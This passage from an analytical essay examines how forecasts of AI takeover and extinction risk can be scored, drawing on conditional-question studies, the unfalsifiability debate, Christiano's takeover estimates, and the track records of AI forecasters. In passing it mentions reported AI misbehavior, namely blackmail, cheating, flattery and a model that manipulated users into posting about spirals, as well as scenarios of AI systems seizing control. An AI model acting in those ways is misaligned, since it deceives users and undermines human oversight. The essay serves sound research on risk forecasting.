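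At least half the participants in each group had some question that would remove 5 to 10 percent of their own uncertainty. The institute illustrates this with a concerned participant whose estimate is 25 percent and who gives an event a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, the estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it rises to 29.7 percent. The drop would be a large change of mind, but the event is more likely not to happen, which would move the estimate by less than 5 points.

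The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to help much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. This isn't true in general, as the 70-and-10 example shows, but it is a reasonable guess here. Suppose everyone agreed that the risk of catastrophe would be 40 percent if some event happened by 2030 and almost zero if it didn't. To arrive at their 20 percent risk, the concerned group would have to give the event a 50 percent chance, while the skeptics, at 0.12 percent, would have to give it a 0.3 percent chance. Well-informed people seldom disagree that sharply about the next few years.

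Much of this dispute concerned later decades. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people in most economically important mental work by 2100 (88 percent for the concerned group and 90 for the skeptics). The concerned group's median chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, was 40 percent, and the skeptics' was 30. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450, so a question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle that difference.

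### Questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues, at the same institute, tried to produce better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time. They asked each person for events that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interview produced a *conditional tree*, a diagram of these events showing what the person's estimate of extinction risk would be if each one happened. From these trees, the team wrote 75 forecast questions.

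Eight superforecasters spent about a minute estimating each of the 75 questions from the interviews, then around 20 minutes on each of the most promising. McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative.

However, nine times a small number is still small. The table shows what share of their uncertainty about extinction the superforecasters expected each answer to remove.

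| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with no effective response? | interviews | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement by 2030? | interviews | 3.6% |
| Does OpenAI announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027? | forecasting sites | 0.3% |
| Does AI match human intelligence by 2040? | forecasting sites | 0.1% |

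A single respondent accounts for most of the 3.6 percent. That person gave the event only a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Without that answer, the average would have been about 0.5 percent.

All these figures also depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds, and there is some reason to doubt those predictions. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 1 to 4.2 percent, although none of the questions had resolved. Most of the questions were expected to move them by less than that.

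Several questions together are more informative than one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of answers to the four top questions. On average, they would be 10.7 times as worried if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as worried if none did. Anyone can forecast the four most informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series on Metaculus.

The study also suggests that it is hard to guess which questions will matter to someone else. To save the experts' time, McCaslin's team had asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to choose questions for them, but the choices barely matched what the experts later said. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the team had drawn at random from the low-ranked half, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Learning whether there would be human-level AI by 2040 would have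 removed 4 percent of the experts' uncertainty, though the question was nearly worthless to the superforecasters. Each side should therefore rate the questions itself.

All this took more than 20 interviews and a great deal of writing. AI could reduce this work. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among their remaining challenges.

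### The charge of unfalsifiability

The search for earlier questions assumes that each view implies something about the near future. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) deny that the best-known argument for AI catastrophe does so. Their essay, written for the website of the startup Mechanize, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will develop strange goals that nobody chose, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

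Since no superintelligence exists yet, Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behavior as weak evidence because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They add that the misbehavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is familiar from humans and so is no sign of alien goals.

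In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. replies line by line and points out that no current model could take over or survive without people. A model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now, so both theories predict no attempts. S.K. also gives an odder example than blackmail, a version of GPT-4o that developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post about it online.

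Other defenders argue that an end state can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. A beginner playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without predicting a single move, and someone who drops an ice cube into hot tea knows that it will melt but not which part will melt last. They also argue that a claim isn't false just because it is hard to test. If "AI will kill everyone" can't be tested in advance, neither can "AI will not kill everyone", and the difficulty can't count against both.

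The logical point is right, but the examples also support the critics. The beginner can predict losing to the program because it has beaten strong players in thousands of games, and the physics of melting ice has been tested many times. People trust a prediction about the final outcome when it comes from a theory that has already made successful predictions elsewhere, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of evidence. Yudkowsky's successful Olympiad forecast doesn't provide it, because it concerned the speed of progress, not the goals that training produces.

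The cookie example has the same weakness in reverse. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of coworkers and almost none of them are poisoners, but nobody has any experience of AIs that could win a fight with humanity. Barnett and colleagues go too far when they call hidden hostile motives implausible merely because no specific evidence points to them.

How much today's friendly behavior should count against the theory depends on what the theory predicted beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks the theory and its rival are equally likely and that, under the rival, current models had a 95 percent chance of seeming friendly. If they had a 90 percent chance under the theory, the reader's confidence in the theory should fall from 50 percent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, it should fall to 17 percent. Barnett and colleagues think the theory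 most naturally predicts visible plotting, and S.K. thinks it predicts none yet. A reader can't tell which is right without a number written down in advance.

Barnett and colleagues show that the behavior of current models can't support near-certainty of doom, and their opponents show that it can't support near-certainty of safety either. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems while AIs are still only moderately powerful. Both this hopeful view and the gloomy one need nearer-term predictions.

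Researchers can test one part of this disagreement now. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there will be no simple, predictable relationship between what developers intend and the preferences an AI ends up with. Barnett and colleagues hold that "you do get what you train for". Researchers could show both sides the training plan for a small model, have independent experts predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations, then train the model and check the predictions. If one side expected 80 percent of such predictions to succeed and the other expected 50, about 15 independent trials would usually bring the odds to 20 to 1. The result would apply only to small models, so the two sides would still have to debate whether powerful ones are different.

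### Kokotajlo and Erdil on 2027

Ege Erdil, one of the three Mechanize essayists and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his disagreement with Kokotajlo on a podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI research, which produces better AIs. Erdil doubts that the loop can run for long on a fixed supply of computing power and data.

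Both made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he gave about 2045 for an AI that can do everything a remote worker does.

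The games and the laundry make poor test questions for this pair, because Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much as Erdil does. If Kokotajlo gave them a 90 percent chance and Erdil gave them 80, a yes would favor Kokotajlo by only 1.1 to 1. A no would favor Erdil by 2 to 1, but he would have given it only a 20 percent chance. These questions would be more useful for testing either man's view against that of someone who expects AI progress to stall.

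Full automation of AI research is a more promising question. The table uses 55 percent as Kokotajlo's main estimate. It also lists the chance each forecaster gives to automation in 2027, 55 percent for Kokotajlo and 15 percent for Erdil. Those two chances are invented, as are the estimates after each answer.

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| If AI research is fully automated in 2027 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
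| If it isn't | 24% | 13% | 11 points |

On these numbers, the answer would remove about 24 percent of Kokotajlo's uncertainty and 14 percent of Erdil's, and either answer would bring their views closer together. Depending on the answer, the result would favor Kokotajlo by 3.7 to 1 or Erdil by 1.9 to 1. The best 2030 question from the interviews was expected to remove only 3.6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by 2100, partly because so much can happen after 2030.

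Erdil might not react that way, though, because he mainly doubts that automated research would set off an explosion. If automation raised his estimate only to 35 percent, a yes would widen the gap from 35 to 45 points. They would then need a second question about the feedback loop itself, which is whether AI research speeds up when computing power doesn't grow. A company could set aside a fixed amount of computing power for experiments throughout 2027, and METR could measure how quickly the company's AIs reduce the cost of training a model to a given test score. Beforehand, Kokotajlo and Erdil would each forecast the speedup and say what figure would change their minds.

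They would also have to say what they would do differently if they changed their minds. Patel reports that both already think the world needs a serious plan, whichever of them is right, so no answer would change that. But an answer could change Erdil's view that it is too early for a pause. If he would support one once his estimate passed 50 percent, then automation in 2027 would change his advice if it raised his estimate to 60 percent, but not if it raised it only to 35.

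## Scoring claims that resolve late, conditionally or never

Even the best questions that resolve earlier don't produce a score for the distant claim itself. Paul Christiano's forecasts of AI takeover show why that claim is hard to score. In November 2026 he gave one estimate for the next year and another for the next three years. The three-year estimate is conditional, and he hopes governments will act in time to prevent a takeover. If a takeover did happen, people might be unable to score anyone's forecasts.

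### What the takeover estimates mean

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, at a series of lectures in Toronto, put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

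The one-year estimate comes from a podcast interview published on November 16 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), in which Christiano described the danger as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He expected the risk to be significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them significantly. The 10 percent estimate, unlike the coin flip, therefore allows for the possibility that developers slow down.

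News reports blurred the condition and the dates. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) makes the estimate depend on AI companies failing "to take proactive steps". That is a different condition, because a company can take a proactive step, such as hiring more safety researchers, and still build as fast as it can. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, moved the near-even odds to "the next year or so" and credited Christiano with a one-year estimate of 20 percent. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, attributes that estimate to Buck Shlegeris, the head of another research group. Anyone scoring a spoken forecast should work from the recording.

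The mismatch matters when someone turns the two numbers into yearly claims. If both numbers had the same condition, the chance of getting through years two and three without a takeover would be 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, which means a risk of about 25 percent in each year. But at full speed the first-year risk is more than 10 percent, so the risk in the later years must be lower. If the first-year risk is 20 percent, the risk in each later year is 21 percent.

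| Series | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3, each | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, if the first year were 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Full speed, if the first year were 20% | 20% | 21% | 50% |
| Christiano in September, all things considered | 4% | 6% | 15% |

The last row comes from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He gave a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over one year and 15 percent over three, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a stable model. Neither number is conditional, so a tester can score them as a series. The first claim is 4 percent by September 2027. If no such loss of control has happened by then, the next is about 6 percent by September 2028, and so on.

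It is unclear whether he became more worried between September and November. A risk "more like" 10 percent than 1 percent could be anything above 5.5 percent, the midpoint. But many people compare small risks by ratio, and by ratio 4 percent is already closer to 10 than to 1, because 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4.

Splitting a three-year claim into yearly ones produces scores sooner but adds no evidence. In the first row of the table, a skeptic who is certain there will be no takeover would lead by 1.1 to 1 after one quiet year, 1.5 to 1 after two and 2 to 1 after three. A single three-year claim would also give 2 to 1. A takeover would refute the skeptic completely, but the survivors would be unlikely to record the result, so the lower forecast wins in nearly every future where forecasts are still being scored.

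### Conditions that can void the forecast

A *conditional forecast* counts only if a stated condition is met. If it isn't, the forecast is void and the tester records no score. Christiano's coin flip will probably be void because, according to Dellinger, Christiano said that companies like OpenAI won't build as fast as they can.

A void forecast is harmless if everyone agrees that it is void, but a vague condition lets people argue about that afterward. Almost any three-year period will include a delayed product, a new safety rule or a chip shortage, and a forecaster whose prediction failed can call any of these a slowdown.

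Suppose a forecaster makes 100 separate 50 percent forecasts of serious AI accidents, each with the condition "unless development slows". Twenty of the accidents happen, and the forecaster counts all 20 as successes. In 60 of the other 80 cases, the forecaster finds some sort of slowdown and declares the forecast void. Of the 40 forecasts left, 20 came true, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated at 50 percent, although only 20 percent of the accidents happened.

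The tester can prevent this by defining the slowdown in advance and asking a judge to rule on it without regard to the outcome. For example, development could count as slowed in a given year if a law or public commitment delays any leading company's most advanced training run by more than 30 days. The judge should consider only what happened before a takeover, since a takeover could itself stop the companies' work. Yearly claims help because a slowdown in 2029 then voids only the 2029 claim, and those for 2027 and 2028 still count.

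Better still, the forecaster can give a number for each possibility, along with the chance of the condition itself. For example:

- There is a 30 percent chance that development continues at full speed for three years.
- If it does, the risk of a takeover is 50 percent.
- If it doesn't, the risk is 10 percent.

Together these give an overall risk of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 percent. Whatever happens, the tester can score the forecast of the condition and one of the two conditional forecasts. Under the log score, the two penalties add up to the penalty for a single forecast of the combined outcome. If development slows and no takeover follows, the forecaster gets the same penalty as someone who gave that combination a 63 percent chance (0.7 × 0.9).

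Asking for all three numbers can also expose a contradiction. If the three-year risk at full speed is 50 percent and the overall risk is 15 percent, the chance of full speed can't be more than 30 percent, since 0.3 × 50 = 15. Even a 30 percent chance would leave no risk if companies slow down, which Christiano plainly doesn't believe. Either he thinks full speed is quite unlikely, or his overall estimate has risen since September.

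### Forecasts that change the outcome

Christiano gives his forecasts partly to change what happens. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and he used the podcast to argue that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If his warnings persuade people at those companies, the warnings could prevent the takeover he described, and a simple score would then count his forecast as an error because the takeover didn't happen.

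A forecast that influences its own outcome is called *performative*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that in some cases no correct forecast exists. In its example, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a COVID wave is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents the wave. Any forecast above 50 percent is therefore wrong because it leads officials to prevent the wave, and any forecast of 50 percent or below is wrong because a wave is certain without distancing.

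Conditional forecasts solve the problem in this example. The forecaster says cases will surge without distancing and stay low with it, and both statements are correct whatever the officials decide. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a tester knows only which things affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

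A forecast of AI takeover could affect its own outcome in many ways. It might persuade governments to slow development, but it might also attract researchers to safety work, lead companies to improve their security, or convince a rival country that superintelligence is close and worth racing for. A condition about slowdowns rules out only the first effect. The forecaster could also specify how much companies spend on safety and whether foreign rivals speed up, but each added condition makes it less likely that anyone will ever score the forecast.

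Even when a correct forecast exists, the usual scoring rules can reward a different one. Suppose the risk of a takeover would be 50 percent if nobody forecast it, and that people's reactions lower the risk by 4 points for every 10 points in the published forecast. The correct forecast is then about 36 percent, because publishing 36 lowers the risk to 36. But a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 39 percent, which improves the score from 0.230 to 0.228. The higher forecast lowers the risk to 34 percent, and a risk further from 50 percent is easier to score well on.

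The temptation to misreport can be much greater with conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 50 percent at full speed and 10 percent with a slowdown, and the government will order a slowdown only if the full-speed forecast is above 60 percent. If the forecaster is honest, there is no slowdown, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 90 percent, the government orders a slowdown, which voids the full-speed forecast. The tester then scores only the honest 10 percent forecast, for a better expected score of 0.09.

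One of the two remedies Boeken and colleagues describe is to pay the forecaster partly by an ordinary scoring rule and partly according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. A forecaster who shares the decision maker's goals has no reason to mislead them. This is little help with AI takeover, because the most worried forecasters often think the people in charge are too willing to take risks.

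The other remedy is to score only the (q − p)² part of the expected Brier score, where q is the forecast and p is the true probability. This drops the p(1 − p) part, which creates the temptation to steer toward easier events. A tester who sees two independent outcomes of the same process, each recorded as 1 or 0, can calculate (q − first outcome) × (q − second outcome), which equals (q − p)² on average. This could work for break-ins at similar companies under similar rules, but a world takeover wouldn't provide two independent outcomes. The method also doesn't penalize the exaggerated 90 percent forecast, since nobody observes what would have happened at full speed. Testing such a forecast would require the government to sometimes choose at random between a slowdown and full speed, which no sane government would do with superintelligence.

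### Changing one's mind before the answer is known

A forecaster's changes of mind provide evidence years before a claim resolves. Rational forecasters can't expect their probability to rise on average, but they can think it will probably rise, provided the less likely falls would be larger on average.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference in an essay on how people update their views of AI risk. A traveler is floating down a river that has an 80 percent chance of leading to a waterfall. If the waterfall exists, it has a 10 percent chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8 percent. A mile ahead, a sign will appear if there is no waterfall. The traveler should expect, with 80 percent confidence, to see no sign and raise the estimate to 10 percent. There is also a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign and lowering the estimate to zero, so the expected estimate is still 8 percent.

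Someone who thinks that superintelligence will probably come soon and will probably be safe is in the same position. They should expect to become more worried as superintelligence approaches, and relieved later. But there is a limit to how worried they can expect to become, because the chance that a probability will ever rise to x times its present value can't be more than 1/x. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent must be at least 90 percent sure that their estimate will never reach 10 percent. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom must see less than a 1 percent chance of their estimate ever dropping below 99 percent.

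Carlsmith once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these implied a risk of only about 8 percent if such AI existed. When he imagined facing a machine that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant, so he concluded that 5 percent had been too low.

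By this standard, even if Christiano did go from 4 to 10 percent between September and November, the change isn't suspicious, because a rational person can have up to a 40 percent chance of such a rise. The comparison is also slightly unfair, since "the next year" ended in September 2027 for the first estimate and November 2027 for the second. A forecaster who wants others to check their consistency should keep the deadline fixed, for example by always giving the chance of a takeover by the end of 2029.

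When a claim has a fixed deadline, a tester can measure how much a forecast moves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps revising a forecast should, on average, be growing more certain.

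The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. A forecast that starts at 50 percent and eventually resolves loses all 0.25 of its uncertainty, so its expected total movement is 0.25. A single jump from 50 percent to 0 or 100 at the end produces exactly that much movement.

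A forecaster might start at 50 percent, rise to 70 after an impressive new model, fall back to 50 after a disappointing one, and repeat the cycle twice more. Each change adds 0.2² = 0.04 of movement, for a total of 0.24 over the six changes. Yet the forecaster is as uncertain as at the start, with an expected 0.25 of movement still to come.

A forecaster whose probability rises from 50 to 70 percent and falls back three times may be overreacting to each new model, but a perfectly rational forecaster could have the same record. By the 1/x rule, the chance of rising from 50 to 70 is at most 50/70, or 71 percent. Falling back to 50 means that the probability of "no" rises from 30 to 50, which has a chance of at most 30/50, or 60 percent. One full cycle therefore has a chance of at most 43 percent, and three in a row have a chance of at most 8 percent. Among a hundred rational forecasters, a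 tester could expect as many as eight to have this record.

A fourth cycle would lower the limit to 3.4 percent, but that figure applies only if the tester chose the levels of 50 and 70 beforehand. For a test that doesn't depend on choosing levels, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast starting at 50 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of total movement above about 2.07. They believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Three cycles and a final answer produce a total movement of only 0.49, which is below both cutoffs.

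A tester can learn more by averaging the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty across many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the data contain a total movement of at least 3, equivalent to 75 changes of 20 points each. They applied the test to forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test after the researchers removed very brief fluctuations.

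The same method can show what kind of news people overreact to. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sorts news by strength and checks whether excess movement depends on that strength. A study of AI forecasters could likewise separate forecast changes that follow a company's product launch from those that follow a long independent investigation.

The test has several blind spots, and some of them matter especially for near-even claims:

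- It can't detect an error in a change that starts at exactly 50 percent, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who jumps from 50 to 75 at any news at all would pass.
- It can't catch a person who never moves. A forecaster who says 50 percent every month for thirty years has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.
- It doesn't work for a predicted date. A probability has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, which limits how much it can rationally swing, but a date has no such limits. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back and forth by several years, and nobody can tell from that alone whether he overreacted.
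- Careless reporting looks like overreaction. In a study of AI agents, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that random errors in stated beliefs add movement at every step. With weekly forecasts and typical errors of 3 points, they would add about 0.09 in a year, more than a third of the 0.25 that a near-even forecast should move in its whole life.

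### Scoring forecasters against each other

If a claim won't resolve in time, a tester can compare forecasters with one another. In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards two groups of skilled forecasters for predicting each other's answers. If each group expects the other to study the question carefully, its best guess about the other's answer is often its own best estimate of the truth.

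Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those of people scored on the outcomes. In a second study, separate groups of strong forecasters gave similar estimates of how many COVID deaths various policies would prevent, a question that no later event could settle. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for its most distant questions.

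Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match another group can agree without being right. Suppose a forecaster believes that the three-year risk of a takeover is 20 percent, but expects the other group to say 50 because every newspaper has printed Christiano's 50-50 estimate. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's answer, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for giving her own estimate and none for repeating the published one. If the other group reasons the same way, both groups say 50 percent and get perfect scores, and the tester learns only that they have seen the published estimate.

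This problem is more serious for AI takeover than for the questions in the first experiment. Forecasters there could expect the facts to lead everyone to the same answer, but on takeover they may have only a famous number in common. A forecaster with unusual knowledge also has a reason to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to share it. The tester can reduce these problems by keeping the groups apart, choosing people with different backgrounds, and mixing in questions that will resolve soon without revealing how each question will be scored. People who copy headlines would then do badly on some questions.

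*Peer prediction* methods score people by comparing their answers. In the original version, from 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser have the tester use one person's answer to predict another's, then score the first person on how accurate the prediction is. The tester must know how people's answers are related, which is realistic for restaurant reviews but hardly for opinions about superintelligence.

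Drazen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* doesn't require this knowledge. People give their own opinion and predict what share of others will agree, and they score higher if their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent of experts say that a takeover by 2030 is more likely than not, when everyone had expected 20 percent to say so. Those experts score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and the rest score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The idea is that people who sincerely hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they should expect it to be more common than the average prediction.

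That gives people a reason to be sincere, but sincere experts can share the same mistake. Prelec's method also assumes that they all started with the same general picture and differ only in what they have since learned, whereas the two sides of the AI risk debate seem to differ in their general picture too. Reciprocal scoring requires less of the tester and produces a probability, so it is probably the most practical of these methods for near-even claims about AI. Its results are best read as a careful summary of expert opinion.

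### Bets that pay before the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction could never collect after winning, so the person betting against it has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

At first sight the terms imply a 50 percent chance of doom. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and pays $200 only if the world survives, so he breaks even if the chance of survival is one half. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030, because its owner could have invested it for thirteen years. At an interest rate of r after inflation, he breaks even when

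100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (chance of survival)

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance that AI ends the world |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At 5.5 percent, the deal is an ordinary loan, and Yudkowsky could accept it without any fear of AI. Inferring a probability from the bet therefore requires knowing what each man could have earned on the money or would have paid to borrow it elsewhere. With only $100 at stake, publicity may also have mattered more to both of them than the return.

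Doubt about repayment also distorts the odds. If Caplan thought there was a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay even if the world survived, then at 2 percent interest he should have accepted the bet only if he put the risk of doom below 28 percent, instead of 35. Bettors usually protect against this by having a third party hold the money, but here the person who expects the end of the world has to be free to spend it before then.

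We could write the same kind of bet on Christiano's coin flip. Suppose a skeptic who can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere lends $100 for three years. If development continues at full speed and no takeover happens, fair repayment at even odds is 100 × 1.05³/0.5, or about $232. If development slows, the bet is void and the borrower returns $116, the loan plus ordinary interest.

Probably no one would agree to repay $232, even someone who put the risk at 50 percent. An ordinary bank loan already offers the same bet, since no bank will collect after human extinction or, very likely, after an AI takeover. A person who can borrow from a bank at 8 percent would owe only $126 after three years and has no reason to offer a skeptic more. If they agreed to repay $126, a tester using the 5 percent rate would wrongly conclude that they put the risk at 8 percent.

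## What the records of AI forecasters show

Bets and peer scores are substitutes for outcomes that come late or never. Many shorter-range forecasts about AI have now resolved, and in most of them forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Who was too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI progress with the forecasts of several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks a reader who took a company head's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

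Many of the forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table includes METR's *time horizon*, which is how long human experts take to do the software tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
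| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd says he missed because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

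The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Someone who had said 50 percent would have given the actual outcome about seven times the probability he did.

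The panel's own data show the same error. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But the test then had only 15 hard problems, as one reader pointed out, so the gap between the experts' forecasts for 2026 and 2030 amounted to about three problems.

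The panelists were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, when the METR time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

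But by then the superforecasters had changed their views more than the experts had. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Todd's ranking of superforecasters as the slowest group therefore fits their older forecasts better than their current ones.

A tester should score the experts in the same survey as giving AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The institute reports that the median expert expects AGI by 2050, which is easy to misread as a 50 percent chance. That date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50 percent = 40 percent.

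### A group that got 2025 about right

Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI's test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too high on a software repair test (88 percent forecast, 81 actual) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual). They also expected three leading companies to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

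People who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

The survey also included real near-even forecasts. Participants gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of four risks during 2025.

| Risk | Median forecast | Did OpenAI raise it? | Brier score |
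|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Void | None |

Epoch AI credits the median forecaster with foreseeing the rises in cybersecurity and autonomy. But the average Brier score over the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always saying 50 percent. The likelihood ratio favors always saying 50 percent by only 1.07 to 1, so the three results are almost no evidence about these forecasters' skill.

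The persuasion question became void because OpenAI dropped the category from its safety rules in April 2025. A question about a company's own ratings needs a rule for what happens if the company stops issuing them.

### Grading a story by its pace

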